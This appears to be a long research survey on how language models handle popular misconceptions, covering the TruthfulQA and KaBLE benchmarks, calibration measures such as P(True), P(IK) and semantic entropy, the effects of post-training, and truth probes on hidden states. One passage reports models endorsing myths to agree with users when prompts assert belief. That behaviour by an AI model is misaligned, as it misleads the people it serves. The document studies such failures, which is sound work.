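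TruthfulQA's answers have also been public since 2021. A model that had memorised them would do well on the test without doing any better on other misconceptions. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that developers may target TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, in post-training. This isn't necessarily cheating, and it may well make assistants more truthful in general, but it makes the test weaker evidence of how they handle errors they weren't trained to avoid.

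Published scores can also be misleading for more mundane reasons. Namjoo and colleagues report that the highest TruthfulQA score on the llm-stats leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, from a small model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. Current models can do better, judging by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on the binary version more than a year earlier. In *TriEval* (2026), which used 30 TruthfulQA items, three open models scored 40.0%, 63.3% and 83.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations where the scoring program expected a single letter.

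### Newer models and other misconceptions

Other researchers have tested models on narrower lists. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 claims was true or false. The claims, such as that we use only 10% of our brains, come from a 2009 book that debunks them. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), includes ten questions on misconceptions about MRI. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compares people and models on 28 items about autism.

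| Test | Errors by models | Errors by people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 50 claims (Koopman and Zuccon) | Gemini 2.5 Flash 8%, Llama 4 8%, Llama 3.3 70B 22%, GPT-4o 24% | 51% and 63% |
| MRI, 10 questions (*MRI-Eval*) | Opus 4.6 none; Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro one each; Llama 3.3 70B two | not given |
| Autism, 28 items (*When Machines Get It Wrong*) | GPT-4 41.6%, Claude 44.1%, average of all models 44.8% | 36.2% |

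In the psychology test, the models rejected many claims that most people accept, but the answer key marks all 50 claims false, so a model that always replied "False" would make no errors. A fairer test would include surprising claims that are true. Some of the key's answers are also debatable. For example, it marks as false the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people, which a thoughtful respondent might defend.

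Ten MRI questions are too few to rank the models, but Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 all failed the same question. They may have learned the same error from similar text, or the question may just be hard or badly worded.

The autism study suggests the opposite, and its results on individual myths are more informative than its averages. The models did better than people on myths that scientific writing has often refuted, such as that using screens causes autism. They did worse on claims about what autistic people can feel or do, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy, which only 15.2% of the human participants accepted. One in five participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have taught them things that text does not. These results are roughly what we would expect if models reject a misconception when reliable sources contradict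 it often enough. However, this explanation was formed after seeing the results, and GPT-4 is an old model, so current ones may do better.

Misconceptions also vary between languages, because a claim that is common in English text may be rare elsewhere. *GMTW-Ro*, a set of tasks in Romanian, includes "misbelief traps", which test whether a model answers from the prompt when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Models often failed to do so. These tasks don't test for misconceptions, since in such a test a model should rely on what it knows when the prompt contains a false claim.

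### Facts and other people's beliefs

People sometimes cite KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) as evidence that models can't tell facts from misconceptions. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced it, covers 15 models, and the journal version of November 2025 covers 24. The researchers started with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, half of them true and half made false by changing a detail. They used each sentence in 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. In some tasks the model has to judge whether the sentence is true, and in others whether a speaker who has just said "I believe that..." believes it.

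Models did well when asked simply whether a statement was true. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the journal version, reports that models released from GPT-4o onwards were right about 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones. Older models were right about 84.8% and 71.5%, respectively. The gap suggests that older models tended to accept whatever they were shown, which can lower a model's accuracy on false statements even if it ranks true statements above false ones. Most of the false statements were altered facts rather than popular errors, so the 91.5% figure doesn't measure accuracy on misconceptions.

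On questions about belief, newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a speaker's false belief than a true one. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1 from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models acknowledged 95% of false beliefs when the believer was someone else, such as "Mary", compared with 62.6% when it was "I".

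James Zou, the study's senior researcher, describes a typical case in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks the model what fraction they believe humans use. The correct answer is 10%, but the model replies that this is a myth. It fails to report the user's belief, but it recognises that the claim is false. A model that accepted the claim as fact would have no reason to object and might well answer correctly. A low score on this task is therefore not evidence that a model confuses misconceptions with facts, and DeepSeek R1's score of 14.4% may even reflect how readily it recognises misconceptions. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, who was not involved in the study, makes the same distinction between attributing a belief and verifying a fact in Science Media Centre Spain's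 *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*.

The failure still matters to a doctor or tutor who needs to know what a person thinks. It also depends on wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" lowered accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. "Really" can invite the speaker to reconsider the claim, so the model may have answered a slightly different question.

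### What a wrong answer can mean

A model that gives a popular wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, may not know the right answer or may be imitating a common mistake. Rewording the question seldom shows which. GPT-3 said that goldfish have a three-second memory under two different wordings of the question, but this doesn't show whether it had also learned the correct answer.

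Models may also endorse misconceptions to agree with the user, and Koopman and Zuccon tested this by varying the belief stated in the prompt. Models endorsed more myths when the prompt began with "I truly believe" than when it began with "I'm very sceptical of". In a stronger version, the researchers had a model write a passage in favour of each myth and included it in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then endorsed 51% of the myths, up from 8%. It had rejected most of those myths when asked plainly, so at least 43 of the 51 percentage points can't be explained by ignorance. Imitation of popular belief may not explain them either, since the prompt included an instruction to use the information provided and the model may only have followed it. Llama 4 endorsed 4% when given the same kind of passage.

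## Calibration of answer probabilities and self-evaluation

Question tests record which answer a model prefers, but not whether the probability it gives that answer matches how often such answers are right. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities from three models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated in this sense, and concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

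One study calculated a model's confidence in each candidate answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens and dividing by the total over all candidates. The models' confidence was often close to 0 or 1. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave the wrong answer, "respiration", a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00. Confidence also depended on wording. For a question about a character who had practised for months, the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while the synonym "dedicated" got 0.94.

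Several corrections helped, including temperature scaling and further training on sets of candidate answers, which raised the probability of "photosynthesis" to 0.83. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each answer also helped, so part of the problem lay in the measurement. The results are not a clean test of base models, because UnifiedQA, which Jiang and colleagues single out as extremely badly calibrated, is a version of T5 with further training on question answering.

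### Lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues got much better results two years later, using base models and the lettered format. Their four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each answer was a single letter, so a model could not split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

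They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, along with MMLU (exam questions from 57 disciplines), TruthfulQA and two tests of reading and logic. Their calibration charts group the probabilities of all options, right and wrong, into ten bins that each hold the same number of probabilities. They calculated the ECE from only the model's top choice on each question, which gives a larger error.

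The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt included five worked examples. It was worse in BIG-bench's own format, where the model must write out the whole answer. Accuracy and calibration were not clearly related across the BIG-bench tasks, so a model could do badly on a task without being overconfident.

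When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not fix this. With ordinary options, a model only has to pick the answer that looks best, but to choose "none of the above" correctly it has to reject every other option. If a question about Australia's capital offers Sydney, Melbourne and "none of the above", a model that would pick Canberra over Sydney has to reject Sydney without seeing Canberra. This is closer to a test of whether it recognises a misconception.

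Asking about one answer at a time worked better. Kadavath and colleagues paired each BIG-bench question with either its correct answer or a random incorrect one, and asked the model whether that answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Popular errors that the model rates as almost certainly true would fall near 1, but the chart pools too many tasks to show whether misconceptions caused the overconfidence.

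### The TruthfulQA result

The finding that the large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA is based on a chart with one curve for each model size. This finding is the most direct early evidence on how confident models are about misconceptions, although the study reports no ECE for it.

The finding conflicts with the prediction that a base model will be overconfident on misconceptions. If most of the models' high probabilities had gone to popular errors, the right-hand end of each curve would have fallen well below the diagonal.

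However, a model can be well calibrated without identifying the right answers. About one option in five is correct in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form, so a model that gave every option a probability near 0.2 would also lie close to the diagonal. The chart is evidence that the large models did not assign high probabilities to popular errors, but it does not show that they could distinguish those errors from correct answers.

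The format may also explain why text predictors did so well. Questions with lettered options resemble exam questions, which usually come with reliable answer keys, so a model that predicts the text that follows may favour the correct answer over the popular one. Worked examples could strengthen this effect. Kadavath and colleagues drew theirs from the test itself, so any TruthfulQA examples in the prompt would have indicated that the popular answer tends to be wrong. They warn that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

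### Probabilities without options

If the exam format protects a model from popular errors, popularity should matter more when the model reads a claim as ordinary text. Sanchez tested this in *Confidence Cartography* (2026), using Pythia, a family of base models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The test items were examples of the "Mandela effect", in which many people share the same false memory. One is the line "Luke, I am your father", which nobody says in the film. For each item, Sanchez calculated the ratio between the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of the false and true versions, then checked whether this ratio correlated with the share of people who have the false memory.

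It did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for two other sizes. But these correlations are based on only 13 items, and even that number is unclear. The page for the study's software lists nine, as does the YouGov poll it names as its source of human data. The reported p-value of 0.016 for the correlation of 0.65 fits 13 items; with nine it would be about 0.06. Misquotations are also an unusual kind of misconception, because people repeat the false wording itself, which is what a text predictor learns.

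On 25 pairs of medical claims, the 6.9-billion-parameter model distinguished the true version from the myth 88% of the time. Sanchez interprets the combined results as evidence that the probabilities follow how readily a belief spreads in text, not whether it is true. The medical result fits that interpretation if the training text corrects medical myths more often than it repeats them, but it fits equally well with some sensitivity to truth. The study only weakly supports the prediction about popularity.

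### P(True)

People wrote the answer options in the lettered tests. To test whether a model can judge its own answers, Kadavath and colleagues first had it answer a question at temperature 1, which means drawing each token according to the model's unaltered probabilities. In a second prompt, they repeated the question with the sampled answer and the lettered options "True" and "False", then measured P(True), the probability the model gave to "True".

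In an improved version, the second prompt also lists other answers the model gave to the same question. For example, a prompt about the third president of the United States lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, followed by the question of whether "James Monroe" is correct. The list shows the model the alternatives and how much its answers vary.

The researchers tested P(True) on trivia questions, arithmetic, missing words in stories, mathematics word problems and programming tasks. Without worked examples, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably well for the largest model but was badly calibrated. On arithmetic, nearly every sample scored above 0.5, whether or not it was right. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC. This is what we would expect if the model could already rank its answers but needed the examples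 to learn how often answers of this kind are right.

Showing the model other samples helped on all the short-answer tasks but helped less on long answers such as programs. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately. A model has trouble detecting its own wrong answers because whatever led it to produce them also makes it rate them as plausible. Misconceptions are probably an extreme case. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and all five of its samples say "Sydney", it sees apparent agreement and no competing answer. Kadavath and colleagues did not test P(True) on misconceptions, so the good results come from tasks where most errors probably have other causes, such as missing knowledge or calculation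 mistakes. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), output-based methods, including P(True), reached AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64, far below the probes in the same study.

### P(IK)

P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Prompting is not enough to obtain P(IK), so the researchers trained the model to predict it.

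The model first answered each TriviaQA question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". An extra output added to the model, called a value head, computes a single number from the hidden state at the last token of the question. The head and the rest of the model were trained together to predict the labels. Because the loss was log loss, the ideal output for the question in this example is 20/30, or about 0.67.

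The largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. On other kinds of task it was not. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model, where an AUROC compares questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time with the rest:

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
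|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

(The four tasks are the first four in the table, so the word problems were new to the model in both cases.)

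A model can be good at ranking questions by whether it can answer them and still be poorly calibrated. A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic. On the missing-word task it gave almost every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. The Brier scores for word problems make the model look better than it is, because it got most of these problems wrong and a low P(IK) was therefore an easy guess. Training on more tasks helped on every task, but on word problems it replaced underconfidence with overconfidence, so it is hard to predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident on a new task.

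P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. This happened even though the researchers had trained it only on questions without added context. P(IK) was less reliable when the added information was wrong. Incorrect hints for word problems produced lower values than correct hints, but they still partly misled the model.

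A P(IK) value might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared their P(IK) values on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B did. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those that only A did. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but the gaps are small, at 6 or 7 percentage points.

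A model that always repeats the misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital gets the question wrong in all 30 samples, so the correct P(IK) is 0. But the question looks easy because it is short and about a familiar country. A head that learned from trivia to give low values to obscure topics would probably give this question a high one. Training on misconceptions might teach the head to give such questions low values, because its labels come from an answer key, but it might learn only what trick questions look like. Kadavath and colleagues did not test a trivia-trained head on misconceptions or train one on them.

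### What post-training does to the probabilities

All the results so far on lettered options, P(True) and P(IK) come from base models, but most people use assistants. Kadavath and colleagues briefly checked a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of replies people prefer. The model looked very badly calibrated, but applying a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

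With two options, this correction turns a probability of 0.98 into about 0.83. A single temperature worked for all three tests, so this training seems to have exaggerated the model's preferences without reordering them much. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Temperature scaling also can't bring the probability of a misconception below 0.5 if the model rates it above 0.5.

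OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report describes a similar loss of calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even while raising accuracy.

Newer measurements on open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. It also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table shows the ECE in each condition, and the last column compares the base model's accuracy with that of the post-trained model in chat format.

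| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% → 74% |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 68% → 73% |

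Post-training did most of the harm and the chat format added a little. In each family the larger model suffered less. The Brier score also got worse for all six models, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration. (The study uses bins of equal width, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues.)

The calibration of P(True) also got worse. When the models judged each of the four options in turn, the average ECE rose from 0.10 for the base models to 0.29 for the post-trained models in chat format. For the smaller Gemma model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.65. Since only a quarter of the options are correct, an ECE of 0.65 means the model was calling most of the wrong ones true.

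As theory suggested, post-training has mixed effects for users. An assistant repeats fewer popular misconceptions than its base model, but when it does repeat one, its output probability is likely a less useful warning of the error.

### Which kind of training is responsible

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies and still minimises log loss. Later stages optimise something else, such as a reward or people's preferences between pairs of replies. If minimising log loss keeps a model calibrated, these later stages should be the ones that make calibration worse.

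Two studies support this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one that also had direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further supervised fine-tuning lowered a post-trained Qwen3 model's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034, but reinforcement learning and preference optimisation on the same data did not fix the miscalibration.

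Yet *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning itself worsens calibration on MMLU, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that it can do so across languages. These results may not conflict with those of *Know When You're Wrong*, because log loss rewards calibration on the training data, and that paper's training data covered the same seven tasks as its tests. The 2025 study trained models on general instructions and then tested them on exam questions. Both papers that found harm attribute it to this mismatch between training and testing, and both found that label smoothing reduced the harm. Label smoothing trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for each correct token, which discourages extreme confidence.

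If the mismatch explanation is right, we should not expect supervised fine-tuning to calibrate a model on misconceptions unless the training data contain them. Some evidence also suggests that post-training can damage ranking, which temperature scaling can't repair. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tested how well a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's confidence before it starts reasoning predicts whether it will solve mathematics problems. Supervised training on reasoning lowered the average AUROC from 0.594 to 0.526, which is close to chance. The result covers only one model and only mathematics, and the AUROC was already low before this training.

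### Confidence in one's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a base model receives no explicit indication of whether it or someone else wrote an answer. For an assistant, the chat template provides this information. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six post-trained models the same answers, once as the assistant's reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked whether each answer was correct.

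On MMLU, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the assistant's own than when it appeared as the user's. On TruthfulQA the difference was 9.4 points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.071 higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency on MMLU, with a difference of 7.6 points. If the models had mainly been trying to agree with the user, they would have rated the user's answers higher.

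The researchers suggest that a model is confident in an answer it has generated because it would otherwise have generated a different one. That can't be the whole explanation, since putting an answer in the assistant's reply raises confidence by itself. In the MMLU test, they put all four options there, including those the model would not have chosen.

They propose checking an assistant's answer by moving it into the user's message and asking about it there. This lowers overconfidence without retraining. Given the TruthfulQA result, it should help somewhat with misconceptions, but lower confidence in all answers does not necessarily mean that a model recognizes errors better. Plots of their results pooled across models showed no clear difference between correct and incorrect answers in how the position affected confidence.

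### Semantic entropy

The methods so far read a probability from a single prompt. One can also ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers disagree. Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of this, estimating the entropy of the answers from 200 samples per question. Low entropy means the model keeps giving the same answer. On trivia, entropy tended to be lower for questions the model got right. On programming tasks, the method worked less well for larger models because they wrote many different programs that were all correct.

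Farquhar and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with semantic entropy, which compares meanings instead of wordings. A researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The result is 0 if all the answers agree, and grows as they spread over more groups. Suppose a model answers ten times (all the counts are invented):

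| Question | Answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013? | Texas 4, Wyoming 3, Idaho 2, Colorado 1 | 1.28 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra 10 | 0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 10 | 0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 7, Canberra 3 | 0.61 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 3, Canberra 7 | 0.61 |

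Without grouping, the entropy in the third row could be above zero just because the wording of the ten answers varied.

Semantic entropy works for the rodeo question. The model can't reliably produce the answer, its guesses vary, and the high entropy correctly signals that they are unreliable. It fails for the capital question because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not the answers in them. Ten repetitions of "Sydney" therefore score the same as ten of "Canberra", and the last two rows also tie.

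Entropy can be misleading. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital as often as its training texts do, the entropy of its answers is 0.61 when 70% of the texts name Sydney and only 0.20 when 95% do. The wrong answer therefore appears more reliable as the misconception becomes more widespread. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because it only estimates the same shares more precisely.

The method can still be useful on ordinary quiz questions. The calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues imply that when a base model's short answers to such a question nearly all agree, they are usually right.

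Agreement among repeated answers can also overstate how stable a correct answer is. *Illusions of Confidence?*, a preprint from January 2026, reports that mildly distracting context in the prompt can make models fail on facts they had previously answered with perfect consistency. A model that answers "Canberra" ten times out of ten when asked for Australia's capital may still answer "Sydney" when the surrounding text changes.

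## Probes trained on labelled statements

Even if a model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its hidden states may still distinguish that false claim from the true one. To test this, researchers run statements already labelled true or false through the model and train a probe to predict the labels from the hidden states.

### The procedure

Most studies follow the same steps:

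- Collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and label each one $y_i = 1$ if it is true or $y_i = 0$ if it is false.
- Run each statement through the model and record the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ at one layer and one token. The usual choice is the last token, often the full stop, because only there has the model processed the whole statement.
- Fit the probe to some of the statements.
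- Test it on the rest, ideally on a topic that the training statements did not cover.

With logistic regression, fitting means choosing the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

The first part is log loss, which also trains the language model, but here it measures how well the probe predicts truth labels. The second part penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength $\lambda$. The difference of class means needs no such search:

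$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}}, \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{w}^\top(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}})$$

Here each $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average hidden state of a class, and $b$ puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

A perfect score on the training statements means little, because each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and a linear boundary can separate almost any 4,000 vectors of that length, even with random labels. Testing on held-out statements guards against this. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, added another control by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and fitting four kinds of probe to statements that classify animals. On held-out statements, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with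 the trained weights, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

### The founding studies

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, were among the first to train such probes. Their probe was a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which can fit curved boundaries as well as straight ones. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which have 32 layers each, and tried five layers ranging from the 16th to the last. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising which cities are in which countries.

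Later work suggests the curved boundaries were unnecessary. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, 2025) trained both the network and a linear probe on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both reached an AUROC of at least 0.96.

These statements were plain facts and altered facts. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA instead, so their probes had to separate true answers from misconceptions. They turned its questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs and ran them through LLaMA 7B. They fitted a separate linear probe to each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. The probes on many heads did no better than chance. The best probe, on a head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly.

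The 83.3% figure probably overstates how well the model distinguishes true answers from false ones. About 56% of the reference answers are false, so always answering "false" would score about 56%. Clues in the wording also help, as Namjoo and colleagues found. Li and colleagues describe splitting the pairs at random, which would put some answers to the same question on both sides of the split. A probe that had seen "Frozen" labelled false for the question about Disney's body would easily classify "In suspended animation". The figure is also the best result from many heads.

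Li and colleagues went on to test whether the directions they had found affect what the model writes. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each one along its truth direction while the model generated an answer:

$$\mathbf{x}_{l+1} = \mathbf{x}_l + \sum_h Q_l^h\left(\mathbf{a}_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_l^h\right)$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{x}_l$ is the hidden state entering layer $l$, $\mathbf{a}_l^h$ is the output of head $h$, and the matrix $Q_l^h$ converts that output back to the size of the hidden state. The added term moves the output along the direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}_l^h$ by $\alpha$ times $\sigma_l^h$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. ($\sigma$ is not the logistic function here.) For unselected heads, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_l^h$ is zero.

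With Alpaca, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%, nearly as large a gain as Joshi and colleagues got by fine-tuning the same model on truthful answers. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to find the directions. Gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. Since the answers changed, the model doesn't simply ignore the signal. But a stronger push also made the model less helpful, so part of the effect may be a general shift towards caution, which scores well on TruthfulQA.

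Marks and Tegmark used the negated statements discussed earlier to show that their probes did not merely detect probable text. They also shifted hidden states along the difference between class means. Bao and colleagues describe the effect on the model's output as highly causal.

Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, read a model's hidden states at the tokens that spell out its answer, such as "Canberra" in the middle of a longer reply. They found a stronger signal there about whether the answer was correct than at the last token of the reply. However, their probes did not generalize from one set of questions to another, which raised doubts about whether the founding studies had found a general signal for truth.

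### Statements with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on the same kind of statement with "not" added, and accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by proposing two directions in the hidden states. Along one of them, true and false statements separate whatever the grammar. Along the other they separate too, but "not" reverses the order. In a simplified picture, a hidden state has one coordinate for each direction:

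| Statement | Label | General coordinate | Coordinate that "not" reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | $+g$ | $+a$ |
| Paris is in Egypt | false | $-g$ | $-a$ |
| Paris is not in Egypt | true | $+g$ | $-a$ |
| Paris is not in France | false | $-g$ | $+a$ |

The last column is positive whenever the city and the country belong together, whether or not the statement is true. If a difference-of-means probe is trained on the two statements without "not", the means differ by $\mathbf{w} = (2g, 2a)$. The true negated statement then scores $2(g^2 - a^2)$ and the false one scores $-2(g^2 - a^2)$. The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if $g$ is larger than $a$, and gets them all backwards if $a$ is larger. Training on all four statements gives $\mathbf{w} = (2g, 0)$, because the second coordinate cancels out.

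In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on other statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. At layer 7, a direction that "not" reverses accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a general direction that "not" leaves unchanged accounted for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share, and the probes worked well on negated statements.

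A probe with an AUROC of 0 is as informative as one with an AUROC of 1.0, since reversing its output would make it perfect. The early layers therefore carry a strong signal, but not one for truth. Poulis and colleagues describe it as a surface feature tied to the form of the sentence. It could also be a signal of association, which would matter for misconceptions. "Sydney" and "Australia" are strongly associated, so a probe that relied on association might well accept Sydney as Australia's capital after passing every test on plain affirmative facts.

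Bao and colleagues argue that failures on negation come more from the model than from the probe. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with the post-trained version of that model. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

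That may be right, but they counted even an AUROC just above 0.5 as success. They also probed each model at only one layer, which for Llama 3.1 8B was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A probe a few layers later might have succeeded on more topics.

### Transfer to other tasks

A probe trained on plain statements can be tested on their negations, which concern the same facts. Transfer is harder when the probe has to classify answers to a different kind of question, and published results on this seem to conflict.

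Using Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on answers to MMLU exam questions and TriviaQA trivia questions. The probes beat chance on both, and on MMLU they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seem to classify the final answer, with the rest of the prompt serving as context.

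They also used a probe to filter the model's sampled answers to the trivia questions, 55.3% of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. The filter therefore kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones, which makes it a useful but weak lie detector.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on seven sets of questions, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and tested each probe on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets that test factual recall, but transferred poorly to and from biology questions and mathematics problems. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right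 angles. The similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of probes and above 0.7 for the pair trained on two of the trivia sets.

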